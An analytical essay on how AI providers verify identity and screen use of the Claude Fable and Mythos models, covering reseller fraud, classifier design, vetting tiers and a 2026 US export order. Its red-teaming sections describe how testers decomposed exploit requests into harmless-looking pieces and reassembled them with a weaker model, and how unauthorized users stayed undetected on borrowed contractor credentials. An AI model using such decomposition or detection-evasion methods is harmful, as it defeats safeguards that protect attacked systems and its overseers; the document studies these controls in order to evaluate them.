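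Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, when someone opens an account. It has not yet seen a signup fraud campaign that used passkeys, but that may only be because fraudsters can still choose services that don't require them. Okta also sells the feature, so it has an interest in recommending it. Still, a passkey makes accounts harder to create in bulk, and unlike a passport scan, it doesn't reveal the customer's name.

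### A vetted organization with an unvetted user

Verifying a company does not establish who will use its account. Anthropic faced this problem when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited it to vetted organizations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that there were about 50 of these organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

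Members of a private Discord channel that follows unreleased AI models gained access to Claude Mythos the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and found the model with the help of information from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

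The credentials were genuine, so a stricter check on the contractor as a company would have made no difference. A security chief quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Contractors add to the number of people with access, and a list of approved partners may not include them.

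The content of the requests would not have helped much either. The group reportedly avoided offensive hacking tasks so as not to attract attention, and it was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. An unusual login time, one of the clues Anderson proposed for catching "masqueraders", might have revealed more.

### What banks do after checking a passport

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew in 2025 that criminals can hijack the credentials of a verified account, so companies also need to look for abnormal use. A consultant in the same article compared OpenAI's check to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cryptocurrency. Financial rules already combine identity checks with monitoring, since a US bank has to verify a new customer's identity, understand how the customer will use the account, and monitor the transactions.

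The first two steps make the third more informative. Cash deposits of $40,000 a week are ordinary for a supermarket but odd for a student. An AI provider could reason the same way about an account registered to a three-person bakery that sends 50,000 coding requests overnight. The banking equivalent of the rented face is the money mule, who opens an account under their real name and lets criminals move money through it. A bank can't detect a mule by checking their passport, but it might by monitoring the account's payments.

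Even so, most of the alerts never lead to a law enforcement inquiry. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 US banks for its 2018 report *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 1 alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The banks want lighter reporting duties, so they have a reason to publicize low figures, but the official estimate for the European Union was also low. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that investigators looked further into about 10% of reports.

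These figures do not measure precision exactly, because the police may search old reports years later without telling the bank, and a bank may file a doubtful report to protect itself. But they suggest that knowing a customer's legal name does not solve the problem of false alarms.

Banks can tolerate so many false alarms because an employee normally reviews an alert before the bank does anything to the customer. A bank can also sometimes freeze or recover a payment after the review, while an AI provider can't take back a dangerous answer.

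### Costs for honest customers

An identity check creates a collection of passport and face images that is worth stealing. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* describes a theft from a company that handled customer support for the chat platform. Discord estimated that about 70,000 users might have had ID photos exposed, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos. The breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. If Anthropic mainly uses ID checks for appeals, its records will likewise include many people it flagged by mistake.

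The case against Persona is weaker. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files publicly accessible online. According to Fortune (2026), the files showed that Persona could run 269 different checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for unfavorable news coverage. Persona replied that the files came from an isolated testing environment, that no personal data was exposed and that no customer uses all 269 checks (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). Even if that is right, people who thought they were only matching a selfie to a driver's license had some reason to be surprised by what else the software could do.

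Some privacy advocates object to these checks even if the data stays safe. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) calls mandatory age checks a "censorship and surveillance nightmare". The surveillance concern also applies to chatbots, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. Anthropic promises not to train its models on identity data or share it for marketing, but it will hand the data over when the law requires. Paying customers have often already given a name and card number, so the check collects more new information from someone who uses the free version under a nickname.

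Collecting facial data also creates a legal risk for the provider. An Illinois law imposes penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation on companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law in 2021, according to The Next Web.

Other people can't pass because they lack the right document. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement license may have no acceptable ID. On OpenAI's forum, a developer called ryanlldridge reported submitting the wrong kind of image and then finding verification no longer available to the organization. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived. OpenAI does not give details about individual decisions, so it is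 hard for a rejected customer to know whether the cause was a bad photo or a policy.

The harm from a failed check depends on what the customer loses. OpenAI lets customers who fail keep the access they already have, whereas a flagged Claude user who can't provide proof may lose the account. Suppose a provider with 30 million users checks 1% of them, nearly all honest, and 5% of the honest ones can't or won't complete the check. About 15,000 honest people would fail. That could be acceptable if they lose access to only one risky feature, but it is harder to justify if they all lose their accounts and their work.

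Some of those people may turn to a reseller. Okta found that many resellers ask for no personal information, but a reseller that forwards prompts can read them. A programmer who doesn't trust Persona with a driver's license could end up giving an anonymous operator a company's source code. Qian reports warnings among Chinese developers about fraud and blackmail based on such data. The provider also can't tell who is sending the prompts. It isn't clear how often identity checks push people to resellers. Many of Qian's buyers went to resellers because of the regional ban or the price, and neither she nor Okta counted those who left after a request for ID.

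Qian warns that when people sell their faces and documents, the buyer could also use them to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the seller to deal with the legal consequences.

### Making accounts more expensive

The providers' best reply is that a check can be worthwhile even if some people get around it, because doing so costs money. OpenAI presented its check as a way to "mitigate" unsafe use, which is a modest aim. Okta makes the economic argument explicitly for passkeys, saying they won't stop a determined person from opening an account but would make bulk abuse unprofitable. Qian agrees that barriers raise the cost of access, and adds that they create a profitable business for anyone who can lower that cost.

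Resale prices roughly indicate which resellers identity checks would hurt. Suppose a verified identity costs $30, a little more than the Worldcoin scans. A reseller that charges 5% to 15% of the official price earns $5 to $15 from a $100 free credit. If each credit required a new verified person, the reseller would lose at least $15 on each one. Even a check that people can evade could therefore end this kind of resale, if the company giving away the credit carries it out.

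The same $30 would hardly matter to someone who obtained a startup credit. Okta reports that Anthropic's startup credits start at $25,000, which would be worth $2,500 if resold at a tenth of the official price. Checking whether the startup is real would help more than another passport scan.

Subscriptions fall between these two cases. A reseller who pays $200 for a monthly plan and $30 for an identity spends about $8 a day if the account lasts 30 days. If Anthropic notices the resale and bans the account after three days, with no refund, the cost rises to about $77 a day. Doubling the price of the identity would then add only $10 a day.

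## Safety classifiers for the public, exemptions for vetted users

Making accounts more expensive does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, so the provider has to block the request itself. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it wanted to offer the public a model it thought could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It used automated classifiers to screen the public's use of the model, and planned to let vetted users apply to have some of them relaxed.

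### One model under two names

Anthropic calls the public version Claude Fable and the vetted version Claude Mythos. Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At first, Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, the program through which it had been sharing Mythos Preview with selected organizations.

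Anthropic has kept this design through two updates. It announced the latest pair on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the two versions again share one underlying model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Public users lose little outside those subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos, the version for vetted users, scored 75.3%, and Fable, the public version, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

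### How a request gets blocked

To build a classifier of this kind, Anthropic first writes what it calls a constitution, a document that describes in ordinary language which content to block and which to allow. It then creates training examples that fit the rules, trains the classifier on them and tests it. When the rules prove too broad, as they did for biology, Anthropic rewrites them and retrains the classifier.

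The training examples for cybersecurity had to include attempts to get around the rules. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards) that worried it most, then added attacks that automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks these are what would make widespread abuse possible.

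Fable 5.1 is deployed with the two-stage screening described earlier. The first stage is a probe, a small program that reads the numbers the model computes internally while processing a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which reads the conversation. The system uses both results to decide whether to block.

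Published figures show that this kind of screening now takes much less compute. The first Constitutional Classifiers paper, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reported that the classifiers raised the share of production traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cut the compute used for screening by a factor of 40 compared with a classifier that reads every exchange, and lowered the refusal rate to 0.05%. But those systems guarded a narrow set of weapons-related topics. Fable's classifiers cover most of biology and much of computer security, so there is no reason to expect the same error rates.

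A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. The invented numbers below illustrate how three thresholds might perform on 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 970 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 995 | 50,000 |

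Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 25 more harmful requests and flags 40,000 more harmless ones, or 1,600 for each additional harmful request caught. That would be far too many for a spam filter, but it might be reasonable if one of the 25 requests could lead to an epidemic.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks for this reason. A request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifier. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and it acknowledges that a wider margin means more false positives.

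The fallback makes a wide margin tolerable because a flagged user still gets an answer from a good model. Anthropic also bases a simple safety argument on it. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tests, and Anthropic concluded that an attacker gains nothing over the older model. This argument applies only to requests that the classifiers catch.

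### Four categories of security work

Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories. The table shows how it described the treatment of each in Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, exporting stolen data, sabotaging a power plant, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
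| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware, studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from errors |

In high-risk dual-use work, the content of a request doesn't show whether the request is legitimate. Security firms routinely break into their clients' networks with permission, using the same techniques as criminals because their job is to imitate them. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in its context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It therefore decided to block the whole category until it could better restrict access to people it knew were acting properly.

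That is an unusually clear admission from a company that had just built an elaborate system for detecting behavior. It also requires knowing both who someone is and whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to an attack on it. A passport check can establish only the first.

Anthropic's limits on finding vulnerabilities depend on what other available models can do. If many of them can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks defenders gain more than attackers from letting Fable find it too. If only Fable could find it, Anthropic wants the request blocked. The same request can therefore go from dangerous to acceptable as competitors improve. An automated classifier can't easily apply this standard, because the text of a request doesn't show how hard the flaw will be to find.

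Fable 5.1 uses a simpler test. According to the Anthropic system card, it looks for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. People who maintain a program normally have its source code and attackers often don't, so having the code is rough evidence of who is asking. That evidence is weak when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code. The test also disadvantages researchers examining a product whose maker won't share the code.

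### False positives at launch and after

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. The imaginary service from the first section has 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. At a 5% trigger rate, it would send 500,000 sessions a day to the weaker model. Even if those included all 100 harmful sessions, only 0.02% of the flags would be correct.

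Fallbacks were spread unevenly across users, which the average does not show. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would have seen a fallback on almost every question about the subject, while a novelist might never have seen one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it so that people in other fields would not have to wait weeks or months for the model.

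Anthropic started so broadly because useful and dangerous biology can look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure crash. Anthropic also thinks sophisticated attackers know how to present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

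In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could then ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests that involved virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

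The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, not how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. If 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch included one harmful request, and the new classifier produced 150 fallbacks including that one, precision would have risen from 0.1% to 0.7%. That would be a large improvement for users, but more than 99% of flags would still be wrong.

The Fable 5.1 system card defines a false positive as blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Penetration testers break into clients' systems with permission, so their work is legitimate by any ordinary standard. But Fable is supposed to block exploit writing, so blocking a tester who asks for an exploit counts as a success. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. That improvement is for ordinary programmers and defenders, and the count leaves out penetration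 testers who are blocked from writing exploits.

### What gets through

A narrower classifier may also miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the revised biology classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the August announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% came entirely from a more accurate classifier or partly from a more lenient one.

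Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers got the maximum score on a set of harmful examples that Anthropic chose. This is a good sign, but attackers will look for requests Anthropic didn't think of. The miss rate on real traffic would be hard to measure. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a team that reviewed 100,000 unflagged sessions by hand would expect to find at most about one harmful session.

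Tests by outside companies show how an attacker might proceed. Anthropic hired the companies and published the results itself, though it names them and describes what they did. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks, and no way to get a complete exploit from Fable alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to check the fix. The testers never showed Fable the target or the goal. In four of those cases, they used a second, weaker model to turn the pieces into a working exploit.

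Anthropic thinks less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, which may well be true for flaws that have been public for years. The method would still worry anyone who relies on reviewing conversations one at a time, because each request really was harmless. The harm came from how somebody combined them, partly outside Anthropic's systems.

Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and it got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. These results are encouraging, but earlier tests of Fable 5 had also gone well before a jailbreak led to the model's suspension in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the retrained classifier blocks that jailbreak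 technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants the remaining ones to be slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them before they do much damage. It keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The classifier judges a conversation as it happens, and the stored records let Anthropic study an account's behavior over weeks.

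### Applying for an exemption

Security professionals who repeatedly trigger the classifiers can apply to have them relaxed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) originally offered one level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
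| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The first tier includes malware analysis, which Anthropic had classed as benign when it described Fable 5's safeguards. People may therefore need an exemption for work that Anthropic never meant to block but that falls within the safety margin.

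Applicants for Defense Access go through Anthropic's usual identity check for individuals or businesses and describe their security work. Red Team Access also requires evidence that the applicant does this work for a living. A testing firm can submit a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must document its employer's security program and its own skills.

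Anthropic prefers to verify identity with evidence it can look up itself, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Several requirements still rest on the applicant's word. Companies attest that they run background checks and control their employees' devices, and in-house teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic relies on that last promise to establish authorization, but has no obvious way to check it for each test.

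Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity classifiers, and only for work in the user's approved tier. Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage are still off limits to everyone, as are requests with a stated malicious purpose. Members must also let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse, except some organizations that were already exempt from data storage. The program is mostly unavailable through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet allow human review of what the automated systems flag.

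The rules also limit how a vetted firm can use Claude for its customers, whom Anthropic has not vetted. A security firm's approval covers work on its own systems, and the firm needs a second approval to use Claude for clients. Those clients usually receive a finished report and never prompt the model. Anthropic is not accepting applications for products that would let a vetted firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Such a product would resemble the resold accounts in the previous section, since unvetted people would be using an account held under a verified name.

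An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, listed reasons Anthropic might reject an organization. The organization's main business might have little to do with defense, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm what it does. Anthropic also considered the country's laws, the risk that the capabilities would leak to others, and the risk that somebody could compel the organization to hand over access. It was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Some of these reasons are unrelated to the applicant's honesty, so Anthropic could reject an honest security firm because of its country's government.

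The current version no longer has the list. It says rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Programs for biologists and at OpenAI

The Life Sciences Verification Program, a separate route for biologists, gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. When Anthropic first described the program, it planned to start with a small number of researchers and keep the cybersecurity safeguards in place for them. The Cyber Verification Program likewise keeps the biology safeguards in place. A virologist has no professional need for exploit code, and separate exemptions limit what a thief could do with either type of account.

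OpenAI started earlier, announcing Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The program combined identity checks with automated monitors, and OpenAI justified it by citing the same ambiguity that Anthropic later described. It is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. With Blue, OpenAI reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on its stronger Astra model. Users need Red for reduced refusals on Astra. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model, an organization needs further approval, and API requests must come from an allowlisted IP address.

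OpenAI puts more weight on protecting the approved account. An individual must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the person logging in has it with them. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Anyone who turns off the required security settings can lose access and must repeat the identity check to regain it. Developers must also select the exemption for each API request, or the ordinary safeguards apply.

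Approved users' requests are still blocked if they look high-risk or too ambiguous. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologized and told their owners to apply again. It didn't say whether the fault had given access to anyone who shouldn't have had it.

### Combining a flag with an identity

Bayes' rule shows why a provider might respond differently to the same request from a stranger and from a vetted user. In terms of odds,

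odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before it × (chance of a flag if harmful ÷ chance of a flag if legitimate)

Suppose a classifier flags half of all harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones, so a harmful request is 50 times as likely to be flagged. Suppose also that 1 in 100 requests from strangers for help with an exploit is harmful. Out of 10,000 such requests, the classifier would flag 50 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. A flagged request would therefore have a 34% chance (50 ÷ 149) of being harmful.

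If only 1 request in 10,000 from vetted users is harmful, the odds that a request is harmful are 1:9,999. The same flag raises those odds to 50:9,999, a chance of about 0.5%.

| | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1:99 | 50:99 | 34% |
| Vetted users | 1:9,999 | 50:9,999 | 0.5% |

If a flagged request from the public has a one-in-three chance of being harmful, sending it to a weaker model is easy to defend. Doing the same to vetted users would interrupt about 200 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so it makes more sense to answer their flagged requests, keep a record and have someone review it later. Treating the two groups differently requires both controls, because the classifier can't tell the groups apart and the identity check doesn't show which requests deserve attention.

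These results depend on very good vetting. To lower the odds that a request is harmful from 1:99 to 1:9,999, vetting has to make harmful requests about a hundred times rarer. If it approves 90% of honest applicants, it can approve only about 0.9% of dishonest ones, assuming that both groups send requests at the same rate. If it approves 9% of dishonest applicants instead, the odds among vetted users are 1:990, and a flagged request has a 5% chance of being harmful, ten times the figure in the table. Providers will struggle to measure what share of dishonest applicants they approve, since they would have rejected any they recognized.

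The calculation also assumes that a flag is equally strong evidence of harm in both groups. This is clearly false for professional red teams, who routinely request exploits for legitimate work. If the classifier flags half of a red team's harmful requests and a quarter of its legitimate ones, a flag only doubles the odds of harm, from 1:9,999 to 2:9,999. Relaxing the classifier for such a team therefore loses very little information, but the provider then needs other signs of trouble, such as a target that belongs to no known client.

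### When someone else uses the vetted account

The low odds of harm apply to the person the provider vetted, but anyone who takes over the account benefits from them. The provider still treats a flag as a 0.5% chance of harm, even though every request now comes from a thief.

Someone who steals a vetted user's account also gets its exemption. If a public classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, 1,000 harmful requests from an ordinary account produce 50 answers. From an exempt account, nearly all 1,000 could succeed if they stay within what the account's tier permits. The model itself may not refuse many of them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

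Evidence of a different kind can correct the mistake. Suppose a login from an unfamiliar device in another country is 100 times as common when a thief is using the account. Suppose also that the account belongs to a defender who rarely asks for exploits, so a flag still multiplies the odds of harm by 50. Together, the two clues multiply the odds by 5,000 and raise the chance of harm to about 33%, the same as for strangers. This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, and a security consultant who flies abroad to handle a client's emergency would produce both for innocent reasons. Asking the user to touch the hardware key again would be a sensible response and much less harsh than a ban.

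Both companies try to make account takeovers harder. Anthropic's Defense Access rules require the secret keys that let software use an account to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From December 15, 2026, the program will stop accepting these keys at that tier and will require members to use phishing-resistant login methods. The physical key OpenAI requires protects against a thief who has only the password.

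None of this stops an approved employee from letting a friend in, as reportedly happened with a contractor's access to Mythos Preview. Limiting the number of users reduces that risk. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of admitting an outsider, an organization with 75 approved users has about a 7% chance of at least one leak, compared with 86% in the earlier example of 2,000 people. But the limit applies to each organization, so 100 organizations with 75 users each would still have 7,500 approved users in total. The 30 days of stored records matter most when an approved user lets in an outsider.

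### Who can get vetted

A natural objection is that these programs favor large, well-connected organizations. An established bank can meet several of the requirements for Red Team Access with documents it already has, such as an annual report and a security certificate. A self-employed penetration tester can't apply for that tier, however skilled, and a new firm without an accreditation or a public discovery must wait until its registration is a year old. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organization for Specialized Access, which probably helps companies that officials already know.

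The disadvantage can compound, because firms with better tools find more flaws, and credit for finding flaws helps a firm get approved. Clients may also start asking whether a tester has access to Mythos, and Anthropic's decision would then affect who gets hired. Smaller organizations also have less reason to trust a process that gives few explanations, because they have no account manager to call.

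The providers can answer that access has widened quickly. In April, Mythos Preview was available to about 50 organizations. Anthropic later added roughly 150 more in over fifteen countries, and today an open-source maintainer with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days. Anthropic says it designed that tier for independent researchers and bug hunters as well as companies. Small testing firms have separate rules so that they can qualify without an expensive accreditation. People who never apply can still use Fable to find and fix flaws in source code.

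Both companies have also offered credits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI committed $10 million and said that capable models can help organizations of all sizes. The credits pay for usage but don't help anyone who can't pass the vetting.

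This reply is convincing for defenders but much less so for independent people who do offensive security work. There is a reason to treat the two groups differently, because exploit writing does more damage when misused. An organization also gives the provider more to check, including a registration, colleagues, past clients and a reputation it would lose. A lone applicant may be just as honest but have no way to prove it. Anthropic could show how much this matters by publishing approval rates for individuals and for organizations of different sizes, which its program page doesn't include. It could also let individuals earn Red Team Access through a long record of careful work in the lower tier. Members must already let Anthropic keep the data that such a record would draw on.

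## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic already had its own controls, classifiers for Fable and vetting for Mythos. The government added a control based on citizenship after a report about what users could get Fable to do.

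### From release to shutdown

The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

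Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat they didn't describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

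Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a government license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

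### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's reasons the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. By his account, the government imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once the bypass was fixed. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

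Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the findings and that defenders need AI models for this kind of work.

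Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what a more determined user could have done with the same bypass. Officials worried about the abilities behind Fable's safeguards, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The government published no tests to support its view. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked for the technical evaluations and for evidence on whether unrestricted models had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

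Anthropic had made the government's alarm easier to defend by describing the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

### Barring people because of a prompt

Even if the administration was right about the danger, nationality was a poor way to identify people who might exploit the bypass. The order didn't require Anthropic to fix the bypass. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a Canadian hospital lost a tool for securing its network.

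Suppose Fable had 100 million users, 70 million of them foreign nationals, and that 1 user in 100,000 in either group wanted to attack somebody's computers. Barring the foreign nationals would stop 700 attackers and shut out 69,999,300 other people. The order's precision, the share of barred users who were attackers, would be 0.001%. The 300 American attackers would keep access. If foreign nationals were ten times as likely as Americans to be attackers, precision would still be 0.01%.

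The administration could reply that it was worried about foreign governments, not ordinary criminals. Lutnick's letter cited a rule on technology that could help foreign military intelligence, and nationality is at least relevant to that. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for acting broadly at first, by stopping foreign access immediately and settling the technical questions later. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, a few days' delay could have done lasting damage.

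But that rule applies to a short list of countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered citizens of every US ally. Resellers in China were already getting around Anthropic's regional ban, and an intelligence service could do the same, or pay an American to open an account.

### What counts as an export

The government used a rule based on identity largely because it relied on export law, which controls who receives a technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader AI safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have had no option but to issue private orders to individual companies.

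Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California gives a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation, which covers any release of technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule, so a French citizen with a green card could have kept using Fable.

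Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. The department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security, which calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

It is doubtful that chatting with Fable counts as an export. A user sees the model's answers but never its source code or weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department itself concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill to let the department regulate remote access was still before Congress when Lutnick sent his letter.

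The department might argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreign colleague that program as a deemed export.

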